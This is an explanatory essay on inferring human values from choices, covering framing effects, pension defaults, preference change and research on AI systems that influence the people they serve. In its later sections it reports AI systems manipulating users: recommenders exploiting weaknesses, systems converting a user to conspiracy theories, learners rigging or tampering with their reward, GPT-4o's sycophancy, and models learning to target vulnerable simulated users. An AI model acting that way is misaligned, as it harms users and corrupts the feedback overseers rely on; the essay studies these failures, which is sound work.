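Models of behaviour over time also need a discount rate, usually a fixed number such as 0.99 that multiplies a reward for each step of delay. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that even a tiny mistake about this number can make the inferred reward almost unrelated to the true one. This is because some rewards cancel out at one discount rate but not at another. Suppose entering a room earns 980 points and leaving it one step later costs 1,000. If someone's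 discount rate is 0.98, the later cost is worth 980 points now, so she behaves as if neither existed, and an observer who assumes that rate can't rule out such hidden rewards. But if her true rate is 0.99, the later cost is worth 990, and each visit leaves her 10 points worse off, which could outweigh everything else in the inferred reward. A small mistake about where her actions lead can cause a similarly large error.

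These are worst cases, and few people's values contain large rewards that cancel out. Skalse and Abate suggest considering only a restricted set of rewards, though the set must then include the person's true reward. They also leave open whether the result extends to hyperbolic discounting. Better models do seem to help in practice. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model of behaviour caused large errors in the inferred reward, and a less wrong model caused smaller ones. An imperfect model of human error can therefore be useful, but in general a nearly correct model isn't guaranteed to give nearly correct values.

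### How long the choice took

People tend to decide slowly when two options are close, so the time a choice takes is evidence about how strong the preference is. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, use a psychological theory called the drift-diffusion model to interpret it. The model treats a decision as a running total that starts at zero. The total drifts towards the better option at a speed equal to the gap in reward, while random noise pushes it up and down. The person chooses one option when the total reaches ½ and the other when it reaches −½. If one choice counts as 1 and the other as −1, then

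reward gap = ½ × (average choice) / (average time)

For the shopper who takes oat milk 73% of the time, the average choice is 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46. The model predicts an average time of 0.23 units, which gives a gap of 1.

The Bradley-Terry model gives the same gap from her choices alone. Sun and colleagues prove that a simplified neural network can't adapt to every new person from choices alone, because it applies one fixed linear rule to the choices it sees, and choice frequencies don't rise in a straight line with the reward gap. They describe such adaptation as impossible, but a statistician with enough choices can do it by using the right curve.

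Response times are more useful when the observer doesn't know whether a shopper is careless with a strong liking for oat milk or careful with a weak one. In the drift-diffusion model, a careful person waits for a larger total before deciding. If the careful shopper has half the careless shopper's reward gap but waits until the total reaches 1 or −1, she also picks oat milk 73% of the time, but her average decision takes 0.92 units, four times as long as the careless shopper's. An observer with both choices and times can therefore tell the two apart, as long as the noise is equally strong in both. The formula above can't do this alone, because it assumes the same threshold for everyone.

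Sun and colleagues tested their method on 42 people who chose between pairs of foods, knowing they would receive one food from the chosen pair at random. They gave GPT-2, a small language model, 16 choices by people of a kind not included in its training data, and it predicted other choices. Its accuracy was 63% without response times and 71% with them.

A shopper may also be slow because the label is confusing or because a seller has hidden a fee, and in the drift-diffusion model the delay would count as a sign of near-indifference. Habit can make a choice quick. The smoker who wants to quit probably lights up without hesitating, so her response times would make her preference for smoking look stronger. Response times are also part of behaviour, so without further assumptions they can't rule out a planner with reversed signs.

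### Knowing someone's weaknesses

A system that can recognise a person's mistakes can also cause them. Gorman and Armstrong illustrate the danger with a simulated video service that picks one of 1,000 videos for a user each day. Five features of each video concern what the user enjoys, such as genre and story, and five concern tricks, such as cliffhangers, to which the user is more or less susceptible. The better a video matches the user on all ten, the more likely the user is to watch it to the end. But the user benefits only from a match on the first five, and watching a video that matches poorly on those is worse for the user than doing something else.

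A recommender that knew the user's tastes and weaknesses, and aimed only to get videos watched, succeeded about 77% of the time. Its users' average reward was −2.4, so they would have been better off doing something else. A recommender that always chose the video the user would most enjoy got only 46% of its videos watched to the end, but its users' average reward was about 3.

Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is more dangerous for an AI system to know people's irrationalities than their values, and that developers should have systems learn values directly rather than learn biases first and deduce values from behaviour. They are particularly worried about the period of development before a system has the right goal, when it might already know how to manipulate people but not yet have a reason to refrain.

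Their advice is hard to follow, since learning values from behaviour requires some account of people's errors. The simulation also suggests that a recommender's goal matters more than its information about users' weaknesses. Gorman and Armstrong describe the recommender that served its users well as omniscient too, so it could presumably have exploited those weaknesses, but its goal gave it no reason to. Withholding information about weaknesses protected users only temporarily. Among the recommenders that aimed to get videos watched, the one that started with information only about the user's tastes did the least harm. But it learned from each day's result which tricks worked, and its choices moved towards those of the recommender that had information about the weaknesses from the start.

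## What can be learned from choices that hold in every setting?

An observer whose model of human error is slightly wrong can reach badly wrong conclusions about what someone values. Some economists have therefore looked for methods that require less knowledge of why people err. They compare what people choose when the same options are presented in different ways, trust the choices that stay the same, and assume as little as they can about the rest.

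A frame is a feature of presentation that changes what people choose without changing the options. One example is a default, the option people get if they do nothing. Until April 1998, a large American health care and insurance firm enrolled new employees in its pension plan only if they opted in. After that, it enrolled them unless they opted out. The firm's contributions followed the same rules under both policies. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, report that 49% of employees enrolled under opt-in and 86% under opt-out. A learner that turned these figures into scores would score enrolling almost the same as staying out for the opt-in employees, but 1.8 points higher than staying out for the opt-out employees.

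Employees may put off the paperwork or fail to notice that they have a choice. They may also take the default as advice from their employer, and so as information about the plan. Goldin and Reck doubt the advice explanation, because employees whom the firm hadn't enrolled automatically didn't move their contributions to the 3% rate it had set for the others.

Some conditions change a choice for good reason and shouldn't count as frames, as when someone picks hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer. To tell the difference, Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, suggest asking what would stay the same if somebody else made the choice for her. A car's colour is the same whoever picks it, so it belongs to the option, while the order in which a website listed the cars affects only the person who reads the list, so it belongs to the frame. This test is useful for an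 AI assistant, which has to work out what its user would want when it chooses for her.

### A ranking with gaps

Bernheim and Rangel propose a rule for ranking options when a person's choices conflict. Option x is unambiguously chosen over option y if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the frame and whatever else is on the menu. If she sometimes chooses x and sometimes y when both are available, the rule leaves them unranked.

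Suppose a shopping app can present oat, cow's and soy milk in four ways. In each presentation, the shopper takes the first available milk in the order shown in the table. Each row adds one presentation to those above it.

| Presentation added | Her order of choice | What the rule can still rank |
|---|---|---|
| Plain list | Oat, cow's, soy | Oat over cow's, oat over soy, cow's over soy |
| Cow's milk preselected | Cow's, oat, soy | Oat over soy, cow's over soy |
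| "Popular" label on soy milk | Oat, soy, cow's | Oat over soy |
| Soy milk preselected | Soy, oat, cow's | Nothing |

The rule can leave some pairs of options unranked, but it never ranks options in a circle. Suppose it ranked oat over cow's milk, cow's milk over soy, and soy over oat. When all three are in stock, the shopper takes one of them. Whichever she takes, the rule ranks another of the three above it, which would mean that she never takes it when that other milk is in stock. So the circle is impossible, as long as she chooses something from every menu.

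If the shopper picks an option from a menu in any frame whose choices the analyst accepts as evidence, the rule also ranks nothing else on that menu above it. Bernheim and Rangel prove that every other rule with this property ranks fewer pairs.

Under the rule, a person's best option may sometimes be one he doesn't take. In an example based loosely on the jam experiment, a man takes strawberry jam whenever the shop has only one other flavour, but takes nothing when it has 30. He may be better off with nothing, or the long menu may have put him off. His choices fit both explanations, so the rule ranks neither taking the jam nor taking nothing above the other.

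When a person's choices conflict over how much to pay for something, the rule gives a range of values. Suppose a student would pay up to $16 for a keyboard after seeing a low number and up to $56 after seeing a high one. The rule implies that the keyboard is worth between $16 and $56 to her.

A value learner that used this rule would have a partial ranking. With only the first three presentations in its records, it could safely replace soy milk with oat milk, but it would have to ask before replacing oat milk with cow's milk. However, a single contrary choice is enough to remove a ranking. If the shopper chooses oat milk in 99 presentations and cow's milk in the hundredth, the learner can no longer rank the two. A seller could therefore erase much of what an assistant had learned by adding one screen that pushed shoppers hard enough toward a different choice.

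Ordinary variation in choices causes the same problem. The shopper bought cow's milk on 27 occasions out of 100 and oat milk on the rest. Unless the observer can find out what was different on those 27 occasions, the rule ranks neither milk above the other, whereas the Bradley-Terry model ranks oat milk higher.

Bernheim and Rangel recognise that conflicting choices could leave almost no options ranked. They therefore let the analyst exclude some choices, such as those made in situations that confuse or manipulate the chooser. The remaining choices, which the analyst treats as evidence of the person's values, make up the welfare-relevant domain.

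### Choosing against the default

To apply Bernheim and Rangel's rule, an observer needs to know what the same person would choose in different frames. But a pension office usually sees each new employee choose only once, under one default. Goldin and Reck show what an observer can learn from such records about the employees as a group.

Suppose 40% of new employees enrol when they have to opt in, and 90% when they have to opt out. An employee who opts in has gone against the default. If a default can only pull people towards itself, she would also have stayed in the plan if the firm had enrolled her automatically. So 40% of employees always enrol. By the same reasoning, the 10% who opt out would never have opted in, and the remaining 50% follow the default. Among the half who choose consistently, the share who prefer to enrol is

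40 / (40 + 10) = 80%

All, some or none of the employees who follow the default might prefer to enrol, so the share of all employees who prefer to enrol could be anywhere from 40% to 90%.

This calculation assumes that the default doesn't affect which option an employee prefers, and that employees hired under the two policies are alike, as they would be if the firm assigned the default at random. It also assumes that anyone who would make the same choice under both policies prefers what she chooses, and that no one would choose an option only when it isn't the default.

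The last assumption fails if some employees opt out because they resent automatic enrolment, but would have signed up if left to choose. Suppose all of the 10% who opt out are like this. Then a quarter of the 40% who opt in are like this too, so only 30% of employees always enrol, and nobody always stays out. If such employees may exist, the range of possible shares of all employees who prefer to enrol widens to between 30% and 100%. Among consistent choosers, at least 80% still prefer to enrol.

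This method would give a value learner bounds that could help a firm decide which default to set but are less informative about any one person. A user enrolled in an opt-out plan may be one of the 40 in every 90 enrolled employees who would have signed up anyway, or one of the 50 who are enrolled only because they did nothing. If she had opted in, an assistant could be much more confident that she wants the pension.

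At the real firm, 49.1% of employees enrolled under opt-in and 14.1% stayed out under opt-out. So 63.2% chose consistently, and 77.7% of these preferred to enrol. Goldin and Reck then worked out the preferences of all employees under different assumptions about those who followed the default.

| Assumption | Share of default-followers who prefer to enrol | Share of all employees who prefer to enrol |
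|---|---|---|
| The four assumptions without the last | 0–100% | 35–100% |
| All four assumptions | 0–100% | 49–86% |
| Also, consistent choosers are at least as keen on enrolling as the rest | 0–78% | 49–78% |
| Also, default-followers resemble consistent choosers of the same pay, age, sex and race | 71% | 75% |
| Also, people go against a default only when they have enough to gain | 56% | 69% |

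Both figures would be 78% if default-followers had the same preferences as everyone else, but the two groups may differ. Education might make people both less sensitive to defaults and keener on a pension. People may also take the trouble to go against a default only when the choice matters a lot to them, and it may matter more to those who want a pension than to those who don't.

The firm's data suggest the groups differ. Employees paid more than $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to choose consistently than those paid less than $20,000, after allowing for age, race and sex. Among consistent choosers, the better paid were about 41 points more likely to prefer enrolling.

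An experiment could reveal more about the people who follow the default. Suppose the firm in the invented example simplifies its form, after which 45% of employees opt in and 30% opt out. The share who choose consistently rises from 50% to 75%. The additional 25% consists of 5% who want to enrol and 20% who don't. So a fifth of those who stopped following the default wanted a pension, compared with four fifths of those who had been consistent before. Goldin and Reck call such a change a decision quality instrument. It works only if the new form doesn't change people's preferences or make anyone more dependent on the default.

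### Distortions that never go away

The assumption that consistent choosers want what they choose is hard to check. An employee may refuse to enrol in a pension under either default because she gives too much weight to this month's pay. The method counts her as preferring not to have a pension. Goldin and Reck acknowledge that the method fails in such cases, just as ordinary revealed preference does. To detect her impatience, an observer would need choices that also vary in timing, such as a decision made now about contributions that start next year.

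Young and low-paid employees at the real firm were the least keen to enrol. They may have been impatient, or they may have expected to leave within two years, before they had the right to keep the firm's contributions to their pensions. Across groups of employees, the estimated preference for enrolling closely tracked the share who were still at the firm after two years. Many of those who stayed out therefore probably had a good reason, although a pattern across groups can't rule out that some of them were impatient.

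Bernheim and Rangel's rule can't detect a distortion that is present in every setting either. It would rank bran flakes above granola for the shopper who visits only the first aisle, although she likes granola better. If every hotel hides its parking charge, comparing guests' choices across hotels won't reveal that they overlooked the charge.

Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, is sceptical of supposed distortions that affect every possible choice. He imagines an economist who sees that Norman never orders salad and concludes that Norman prefers salad but orders other food out of habit. If no setting would lead Norman to order salad, Bernheim thinks we should ask whether the economist has invented the hidden preference.

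This seems a reasonable reply to someone who freely invents hidden preferences, since Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that behaviour alone could never refute them. But an observer has only a limited set of records, and a preference hidden in all of them may still show up in a setting that nobody has tried.

### Excluding choices that people misunderstood

In Bernheim's later approach, the analyst first excludes choices that rest on a misunderstanding of the options or their consequences. The analyst then applies the unambiguous choice rule to the remaining choices, even if they conflict with one another.

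For example, Norma has to choose between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She looked inside both earlier, but now she wrongly remembers bananas in the yellow box. She likes bananas better than apples and apples better than pears, so she takes the yellow box and gets the fruit she likes least. The analyst should ignore this choice when deciding which box to give her. The analyst can do this knowing only that she forgot about the pears, without a complete model of her memory.

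Regret alone doesn't show that Norma misunderstood. She might open the box and wish she had taken the apples because she has changed her mind. But if she explains that she expected bananas, she has identified the error.

A conflict between two frames doesn't prove that either choice was a mistake. Bernheim discusses a study by Raj Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft, who found that shoppers bought less when price tags included sales tax than when the shop added it at the till. They treated the choices made when tags left out the tax as mistakes. But their survey showed that shoppers knew about the tax. Bernheim suggests that the two kinds of tag might instead have made people think about different aspects of the purchase, such as giving money to the government.

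An analyst can sometimes test for a misunderstanding directly. An investment of $10 that grows by 6% a day is worth about $24 after 15 days. Suppose Norman would pay a different price for this investment than for a promise of $24 in 15 days. If he also fails a test on compound interest, the analyst has grounds to exclude his choices about the investment and keep those about the promise.

Bernheim and two co-authors used such pairs to evaluate a lesson on compound interest. People learned the material, and their valuations moved in the direction that corrects the usual underestimate of compound growth. Yet their decisions were no better overall, because the change was indiscriminate. An observer who looked only at their test scores or the direction of the change would have concluded that the lesson worked.

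Bernheim also questions Goldin and Reck's assumption that each person has a single preference behind her conflicting choices. Like Slovic, he thinks people probably often form a judgement only when they have to choose or answer a question. If so, an employee who follows every default may have no hidden preference about pensions for an analyst to estimate. Goldin and Reck allow for this possibility, in which case their analysis would go no further than finding that 78% of consistent choosers prefer to enrol.

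An analyst who accepts conflicting choices can sometimes still reach an answer. Bernheim, Andrey Fradkin and Igor Popov studied which pension default serves employees best. Employees behave as if opting out were extremely costly, and it is unclear how much of this cost an analyst should count. But only people who opt out bear the cost, and they tend to behave as if it were low. The result therefore changes little whether the analyst counts the cost in full or mostly ignores it.

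A value learner that excluded misunderstood choices would ignore the hotel booking of a guest who didn't know about the parking charge, and learn from her other bookings. To do this, it would need to know what she believed when she booked, and a purchase log doesn't record that.

### Three tests that disagree

In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) compared three ways to identify choices that an analyst should exclude. Their experiments involved more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. They call a choice improvable if a planner who had the same information, fully knew the person's aims and could always work out the best option would choose differently. An improvable choice isn't always a mistake, because a shortcut may be worth taking for the effort it saves.

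Most of the analysis concerned small gambles. For example, a person might choose between $23 for certain and an 80% chance of $30, which is worth $24 on average. The certain amount was $1 above the gamble's average value in about half of the tasks and $1 below it in the rest, so someone who cared only about averages would take the certain amount about half the time. People took it about three quarters of the time. They were less cautious when both chances shrank by the same factor, as in a choice between a 20% chance of $23 and a 16% chance of $30, although standard theory implies that such scaling shouldn't change their choices. Economists disagree about whether these patterns reflect preferences or errors.

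The researchers also created riskless versions of the tasks. Each option was still a bag of coloured tickets, but every ticket in a bag paid the same amount. People sometimes had to calculate that amount from a formula, such as 0.8 × $30. One option was always worth more, so the researchers knew which choices were wrong.

To test for misunderstanding, the researchers asked people to fill in a table with the chance of each outcome and what it paid. People got 11% of the gamble tables wrong. They took the certain amount 75% of the time when their table was right and 67% when it was wrong, so this test gives no reason to treat caution as an error. But the test misses some errors, since about a quarter of the wrong choices in the riskless tasks came from people who had filled in the table correctly.

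Under the confidence test, a choice counts as improvable if the person has little confidence in it. People rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They took the certain amount 43% of the time when their rating was below 50, and 78% of the time otherwise. By this test, people err by not being cautious enough.

However, people often reported low confidence for reasons other than a flaw in their decision. The researchers asked 600 new participants to rate eight possible reasons for low confidence. In half of the cases involving gambles, a top-rated reason was that the chosen option was risky. A person can be unsure whether a gamble will pay off and still be right to take it. Only 22% of the cases had a top-rated reason that implied a flaw in the decision, such as not understanding the options. A more precisely worded confidence question raised this to 38%.

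The matching test is to see whether the same pattern appears in tasks where it must be an error. In the riskless tasks, people took the option corresponding to the certain amount 64% of the time, although it was the better one only about half the time. With real gambles, they took the certain amount 76% of the time. Shrinking both chances also had similar effects in the two kinds of task, so by this test caution is an error. The economist Ryan Oprea used parallels like these in 2024 to argue that theories built to explain such patterns probably reveal little about what is good for people.

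But many people had mistaken the riskless tasks for gambles. When their tables showed this confusion, they took the "certain" option 71% of the time, compared with 53% when the tables didn't. Filling in the tables just before choosing also reduced how often people took that option overall, from 64% to 55% in the riskless tasks but only from 76% to 74% in real gambles. Caution about real gambles therefore doesn't seem to come from the errors people make in the riskless tasks.

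Oprea has replied that inattentive people may take similar shortcuts in both kinds of task. If so, people who understood the instructions should be less cautious with real gambles than those who did not. In the experiments by Bernheim and colleagues, they were slightly more cautious. Oprea, however, found somewhat stronger signs of the usual patterns among people who had made comprehension errors.

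Bernheim and colleagues conclude that none of the three tests is sufficient. The test for misunderstanding is too narrow, and the other two, in their current form, exclude many choices for reasons unrelated to whether those choices could be improved. They consider wrongful exclusions worse than missed errors, because other tests may catch the errors that one test misses. Their evidence comes mostly from small gambles, and they recommend trying the tests on other kinds of choice. Until there is a better method, it seems sensible to exclude a choice only when there is direct evidence of a misunderstanding, even though some errors will remain in the data.

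The choice of test could greatly affect how an assistant invests a cautious user's savings. If it filtered her choices with the misunderstanding test or the confidence test, it would probably learn that she prefers to avoid risk. If it used the matching test, it would treat her caution as an error and might choose the investments with the highest average return.

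## What happens when the environment, or the AI system itself, changes what people want?

An assistant that invests a cautious user's savings relies on her staying cautious. If she becomes bolder over the years, perhaps because of the assistant's advice, her old choices are no longer a good guide to what she wants. Removing mistakes from the record won't help, because her old choices may not have been mistakes. People's tastes also change for reasons unrelated to AI, and philosophers and economists studied those changes first.

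### Sour grapes and new jobs

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when someone forms or changes it to fit what is available. In *Sour Grapes*, the philosopher Jon Elster used the fable to argue against the utilitarian view that it is right to satisfy people's desires. If desires adapt without limit, anything we do will satisfy them, so the view gives no guidance. Satisfying an adapted desire also doesn't seem good enough, since the fox would have been better off with the grapes.

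Suppose a woman's local shop stops selling fresh fish, and after a year she has persuaded herself that she never liked it. If the fish comes back and she walks past it, her AI shopping assistant will infer that she doesn't want fish. This is correct about her current preference, but she has that preference because the shop stopped selling fish.

Adapting can also be sensible. A man of 50 who gives up hope of playing professional football and comes to love coaching hasn't fooled himself. Some philosophers would distinguish him from the fox by asking whether he approves of his new preference when he reflects on it, but a record of choices doesn't contain that information.

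Markets and workplaces can change preferences too, and Bowles's survey of endogenous preferences describes several ways this might happen. For example, paying people for a task may weaken their wish to do it for its own sake, and a good reputation is more valuable in an economy where the same people deal with each other repeatedly. Bowles admits that little of the evidence would convince a confirmed sceptic.

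A clerk who is polite only because her pay depends on it is responding to an incentive, and her preferences may not have changed. If she also becomes more polite at home, the job has probably changed her preferences. Bowles therefore counts something as a change in preferences only if it helps to explain behaviour outside the setting that produced it. He cites a 1965 experiment in which Paul Breer and Edwin Locke gave people different sets of tasks. In less than four hours, the tasks changed people's views on how to organise a work group and their more abstract values about the individual and society, which nobody had mentioned. The changes may not have lasted beyond the session.

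Carpenter (2005), in *Endogenous Social Preferences*, found that people cared less about others in more anonymous settings. Market competition encouraged opportunism. This could be a response to incentives, but the market itself also made participants care less about others. By 2017, leading economics journals were publishing such results, and Kranton (2017), in *The Devil is in the Details*, wrote that the profession had "(almost) caught up" with Bowles. These results mean that economists can't reliably predict the effect of a new incentive by assuming that people's preferences won't change.

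### Choosing without counting the change

People may fail to consider how their actions will change them. Dalton and Ghosal (2011), in *Behavioral Decisions and Welfare*, model a person whose satisfaction depends on both his action and his psychological state, which the action helps determine. In their example, drinking adds 1 to a man's welfare and being drunk subtracts 2.

| | If he is drunk | If he is sober |
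|---|---|---|
| He drinks | −1 | 1 |
| He doesn't drink | −2 | 0 |

Drinking makes him drunk, so he gets −1 if he drinks and 0 if he doesn't, and he should stay sober. But if he takes his state as given, drinking looks better by 1 point whether he is drunk or sober, so he drinks and gets −1.

The man drinks whenever he can, so his choices are consistent. A scoring formula would rank drinking first, and so would Bernheim and Rangel's rule, which compares his choices across different conditions. Dalton and Ghosal reach the opposite conclusion because they count his psychological state as part of the outcome, whereas the rule would treat it as a frame, meaning one of the conditions under which he chooses.

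The same mistake can lead someone to keep whichever option she already has. Suppose a woman is considering a new electricity supplier, and losses matter three times as much to her as gains. With one set of figures from Dalton and Ghosal's model, staying is worth 1 to her and switching appears to be worth 0.5, so she stays. If she had switched, she would have started comparing other options with the new supplier. Staying with it would have been worth 1.5 to her, and going back would have appeared to be worth −4. An observer would conclude that she preferred whichever supplier she had, although she would be better off with the new one.

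Some records do show signs of this mistake. Dalton and Ghosal (2018), in *Self-fulfilling Mistakes*, prove that people who make it obey two consistency conditions. If they would choose an option from a menu, they would still choose it after other options are removed, and if they would choose an option from each of two menus, they would also choose it from the two combined. Rational choice must meet stronger conditions, so a record that meets only these two suggests that the person may be ignoring how her choices affect her. The drinker's record meets the stronger conditions too, so it shows no such sign.

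### Bob and the conspiracy videos

An AI system acting for someone can also change that person's state, and training may teach the system to take advantage of this. AI researchers usually describe a task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, add the person's cognitive state, written θ, which covers everything that affects how she judges outcomes, including her beliefs and emotions. In their Dynamic Reward MDP, each step follows the rule

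(next s, next θ) depends on (s, θ, a)

where s is the state of the world and a is the system's action. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, so the same event can be good according to one version of a person and bad according to another.

Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them, and scores being shown them at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores being shown more at +100. If the system stops, he returns to his original state. Suppose that doing nothing always scores 0. If the system shows him conspiracy theories at every one of H steps, and Bob scores each step according to his state at the time, the total is

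−100 + 100 × (H − 1) = 100 × (H − 2)

The system breaks even on converting Bob at two steps and does better by converting him over any longer period. The result over ten steps depends on whether it is scored by Bob's preferences before or after the conversion.

| Whose preferences count | Total if the system always influences Bob | Total if it does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The original Bob's | −1,000 | 0 |
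| Bob's at each moment | 800 | 0 |
| The converted Bob's | 1,000 | 0 |

Recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time are closest to the middle row, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Such a system can change users without being instructed to, because its training rewards it for predicting and using changes in them.

Scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences would protect him here, but only because he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. If the system first learns his preferences when he is already a conspiracy theorist, it will keep him that way, and if he drifts back by chance, it will convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Retraining the system may not help, because the converted Bob would ask for the same thing. They also imagine a therapy chatbot that learns a user's preferences while he endorses unhealthy patterns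 of thought, and keeps encouraging those patterns after he would otherwise have begun to doubt them.

A person's initial preferences can even be a reason to change that person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he becomes.

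Most readers will side with the original Bob, but the numbers don't support that choice. Suppose instead that the system is persuading Bob to exercise. He hates the first session, enjoys every later one, and goes back to hating exercise whenever he stops. The numbers are the same, but the influence now looks like help. Adding Bob's state of mind to the system's description of the world would improve its predictions, but it wouldn't settle which Bob the system should serve.

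### Eight ways to score a changing person

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that a designer might give such a system.

| What the system tries to satisfy | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person's preferences at each moment | It may change her so that she is easier to satisfy |
| Her final preferences | Any influence is acceptable if she ends up approving |
| Her initial preferences | It may lock them in, or make her later self miserable |
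| The preferences she would have had without the system | It can't help her improve on them, and may still influence her badly |
| Her preferences at each moment, provided they develop as they would have without the system | It may be able to do almost nothing |
| Her preferences at the next step only | It may still influence her, and it is less capable |
| One set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose them |
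| Every set of preferences she could come to have | It may be able to do almost nothing |

They proposed the last objective themselves and call it ParetoUD, where UD stands for "unambiguous desirability". A system may follow a policy π only if

expected reward of π under R_θ ≥ expected reward of doing nothing under R_θ

for every θ the person could reach. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that can't be improved for one version of her without making things worse for another. This allows some influence. A tutor could change a student's tastes if the student would be no worse off by the standards of any version of herself.

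The system can do nothing for Bob under this rule, because his original self loses 100 points for every conspiracy video. It also couldn't persuade him to exercise. The system can't act if even one version of a person objects, much as Bernheim and Rangel's rule can't rank two options if the person has made even one contrary choice.

The examples prove that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. They also assume that the designer knows exactly how Bob would judge everything in each state, which makes the designer's job easier than it would be in practice. The two Bobs disagree even under this assumption, which suggests that better data about people won't remove the disagreement. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people often help friends who are changing, and do so in ways that everyone finds acceptable, without a theory of whose preferences count.

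### Planning less far ahead

A system that plans only one or two steps ahead gains nothing by converting Bob, so some researchers recommend short horizons. A short horizon also rules out influence that takes many steps, such as slowly wearing down someone's objections.

However, some influence has an immediate benefit. Suppose an honest recommendation gives a website 2 points each time, while clickbait gives it 3 the first time and 1 each time after that because the user stops trusting the site. A system that maximizes only its next score picks clickbait. Over three steps, honest recommendations total 6 points and clickbait totals 5, so a system that maximizes the three-step total avoids clickbait. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

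The problem with Bob returns when the system has a long horizon. Carroll and colleagues consider simple cases in which a person can change only once and can't change back. They prove that if her average approval after the change would be higher than the best average without it, a system that serves her preferences at each moment will change her whenever its horizon is long enough. A change that loses 1,000 points once and then gains an extra point a day makes up the loss after 1,000 days, which is not long for an assistant that someone keeps for years.

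A short horizon also fails if the system serves the person's final preferences. After one step, Bob is already a conspiracy theorist and approves of what the system did. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback resembles this case, because people judge an answer after reading it. An answer can therefore earn a high score by flattering or misleading the reader.

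### When the learner picks its teacher

A system that doesn't yet know what someone wants can influence what it learns by choosing how to find out. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, illustrate this with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Banking is easier, so the child will earn 10 points if the answer is "banker" and 1 point if it is "doctor". If she knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor", she will earn more points by asking her mother.

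Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the learner's actions can change which reward function it will end up with on average. Such a learner may do things that are bad by every standard it could adopt. Suppose asking the mother loses the child a point, whatever her career. The child still asks her, because 9 points is better than 1. But a child who already knew whether she should be a banker or a doctor would avoid that loss by asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process leads to this kind of waste under some reassignment of its reward functions.

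The learner may also avoid finding out what people want. In one of their simulations, both parents would say "doctor" if asked, and the learner could predict this. But its rules treated the two careers as equally likely to be right until it asked. It never did, and collected the banker's money instead. It earned 4.9 points by its own mixed standard, but −0.1 by the doctor's standard.

An agent can still manipulate an unriggable learning process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the rule so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. The chance of being rewarded for a white victory is 50% either way, so the process is unriggable, but the agent will reverse the rule because losing on purpose is easy.

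Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend a stronger condition. They call a learning process uninfluenceable if the correct reward function depends only on facts that the learner's actions can't change. If an agent is told to follow the instructions that someone will put in an envelope in an hour, it can put in its own. It gains nothing by tampering if it is told instead to follow the instructions that *would have been* in the envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. A shopping assistant built this way would try to get what its user would have wanted if she had never installed it.

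That is close to the fourth objective in Carroll and colleagues' table and has the same drawback, since the assistant couldn't act on any improvement in her tastes that it had helped bring about. It also conflicts with ordinary practice, because designers would have to settle a great deal in advance. Armstrong and colleagues note that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable.

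A reader commenting on *Learning and manipulating learning*, an online explanation of the paper, pointed out another gap. If the designers fix the reward from the start as the amount the teacher smiles, the agent can't influence which reward function it has, so it meets the condition. But it could still earn a high reward by drugging the teacher. A badly chosen goal can therefore give the system a reason to change the person even when the condition is met.

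### Evidence from real systems

Digital platforms affect what people feel and think. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite an experiment in which Facebook altered what 689,003 users saw and very slightly shifted the emotions they expressed. In another experiment, people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 US elections followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. Both results suggest that a platform affects some of the things a person's preferences depend on, but neither shows that Facebook changed what people value.

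The evidence is clearer that training on users' approval changes how AI systems behave. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thought that this and other changes had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI released the update.

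In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on ratings from simulated users, some of whom rewarded harmful encouragement. One model urged a simulated recovering addict to take methamphetamine. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable in this way, models learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating everyone else normally. A developer who checked a small sample of conversations could easily miss this. Some attempts to prevent the manipulation made it subtler. The researchers decided how the simulated users would respond, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from such feedback, not how often real people give it.

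People seem to reward sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic chatbot became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again. A developer who trained on those ratings would therefore reinforce the behaviour that had changed people's attitudes.

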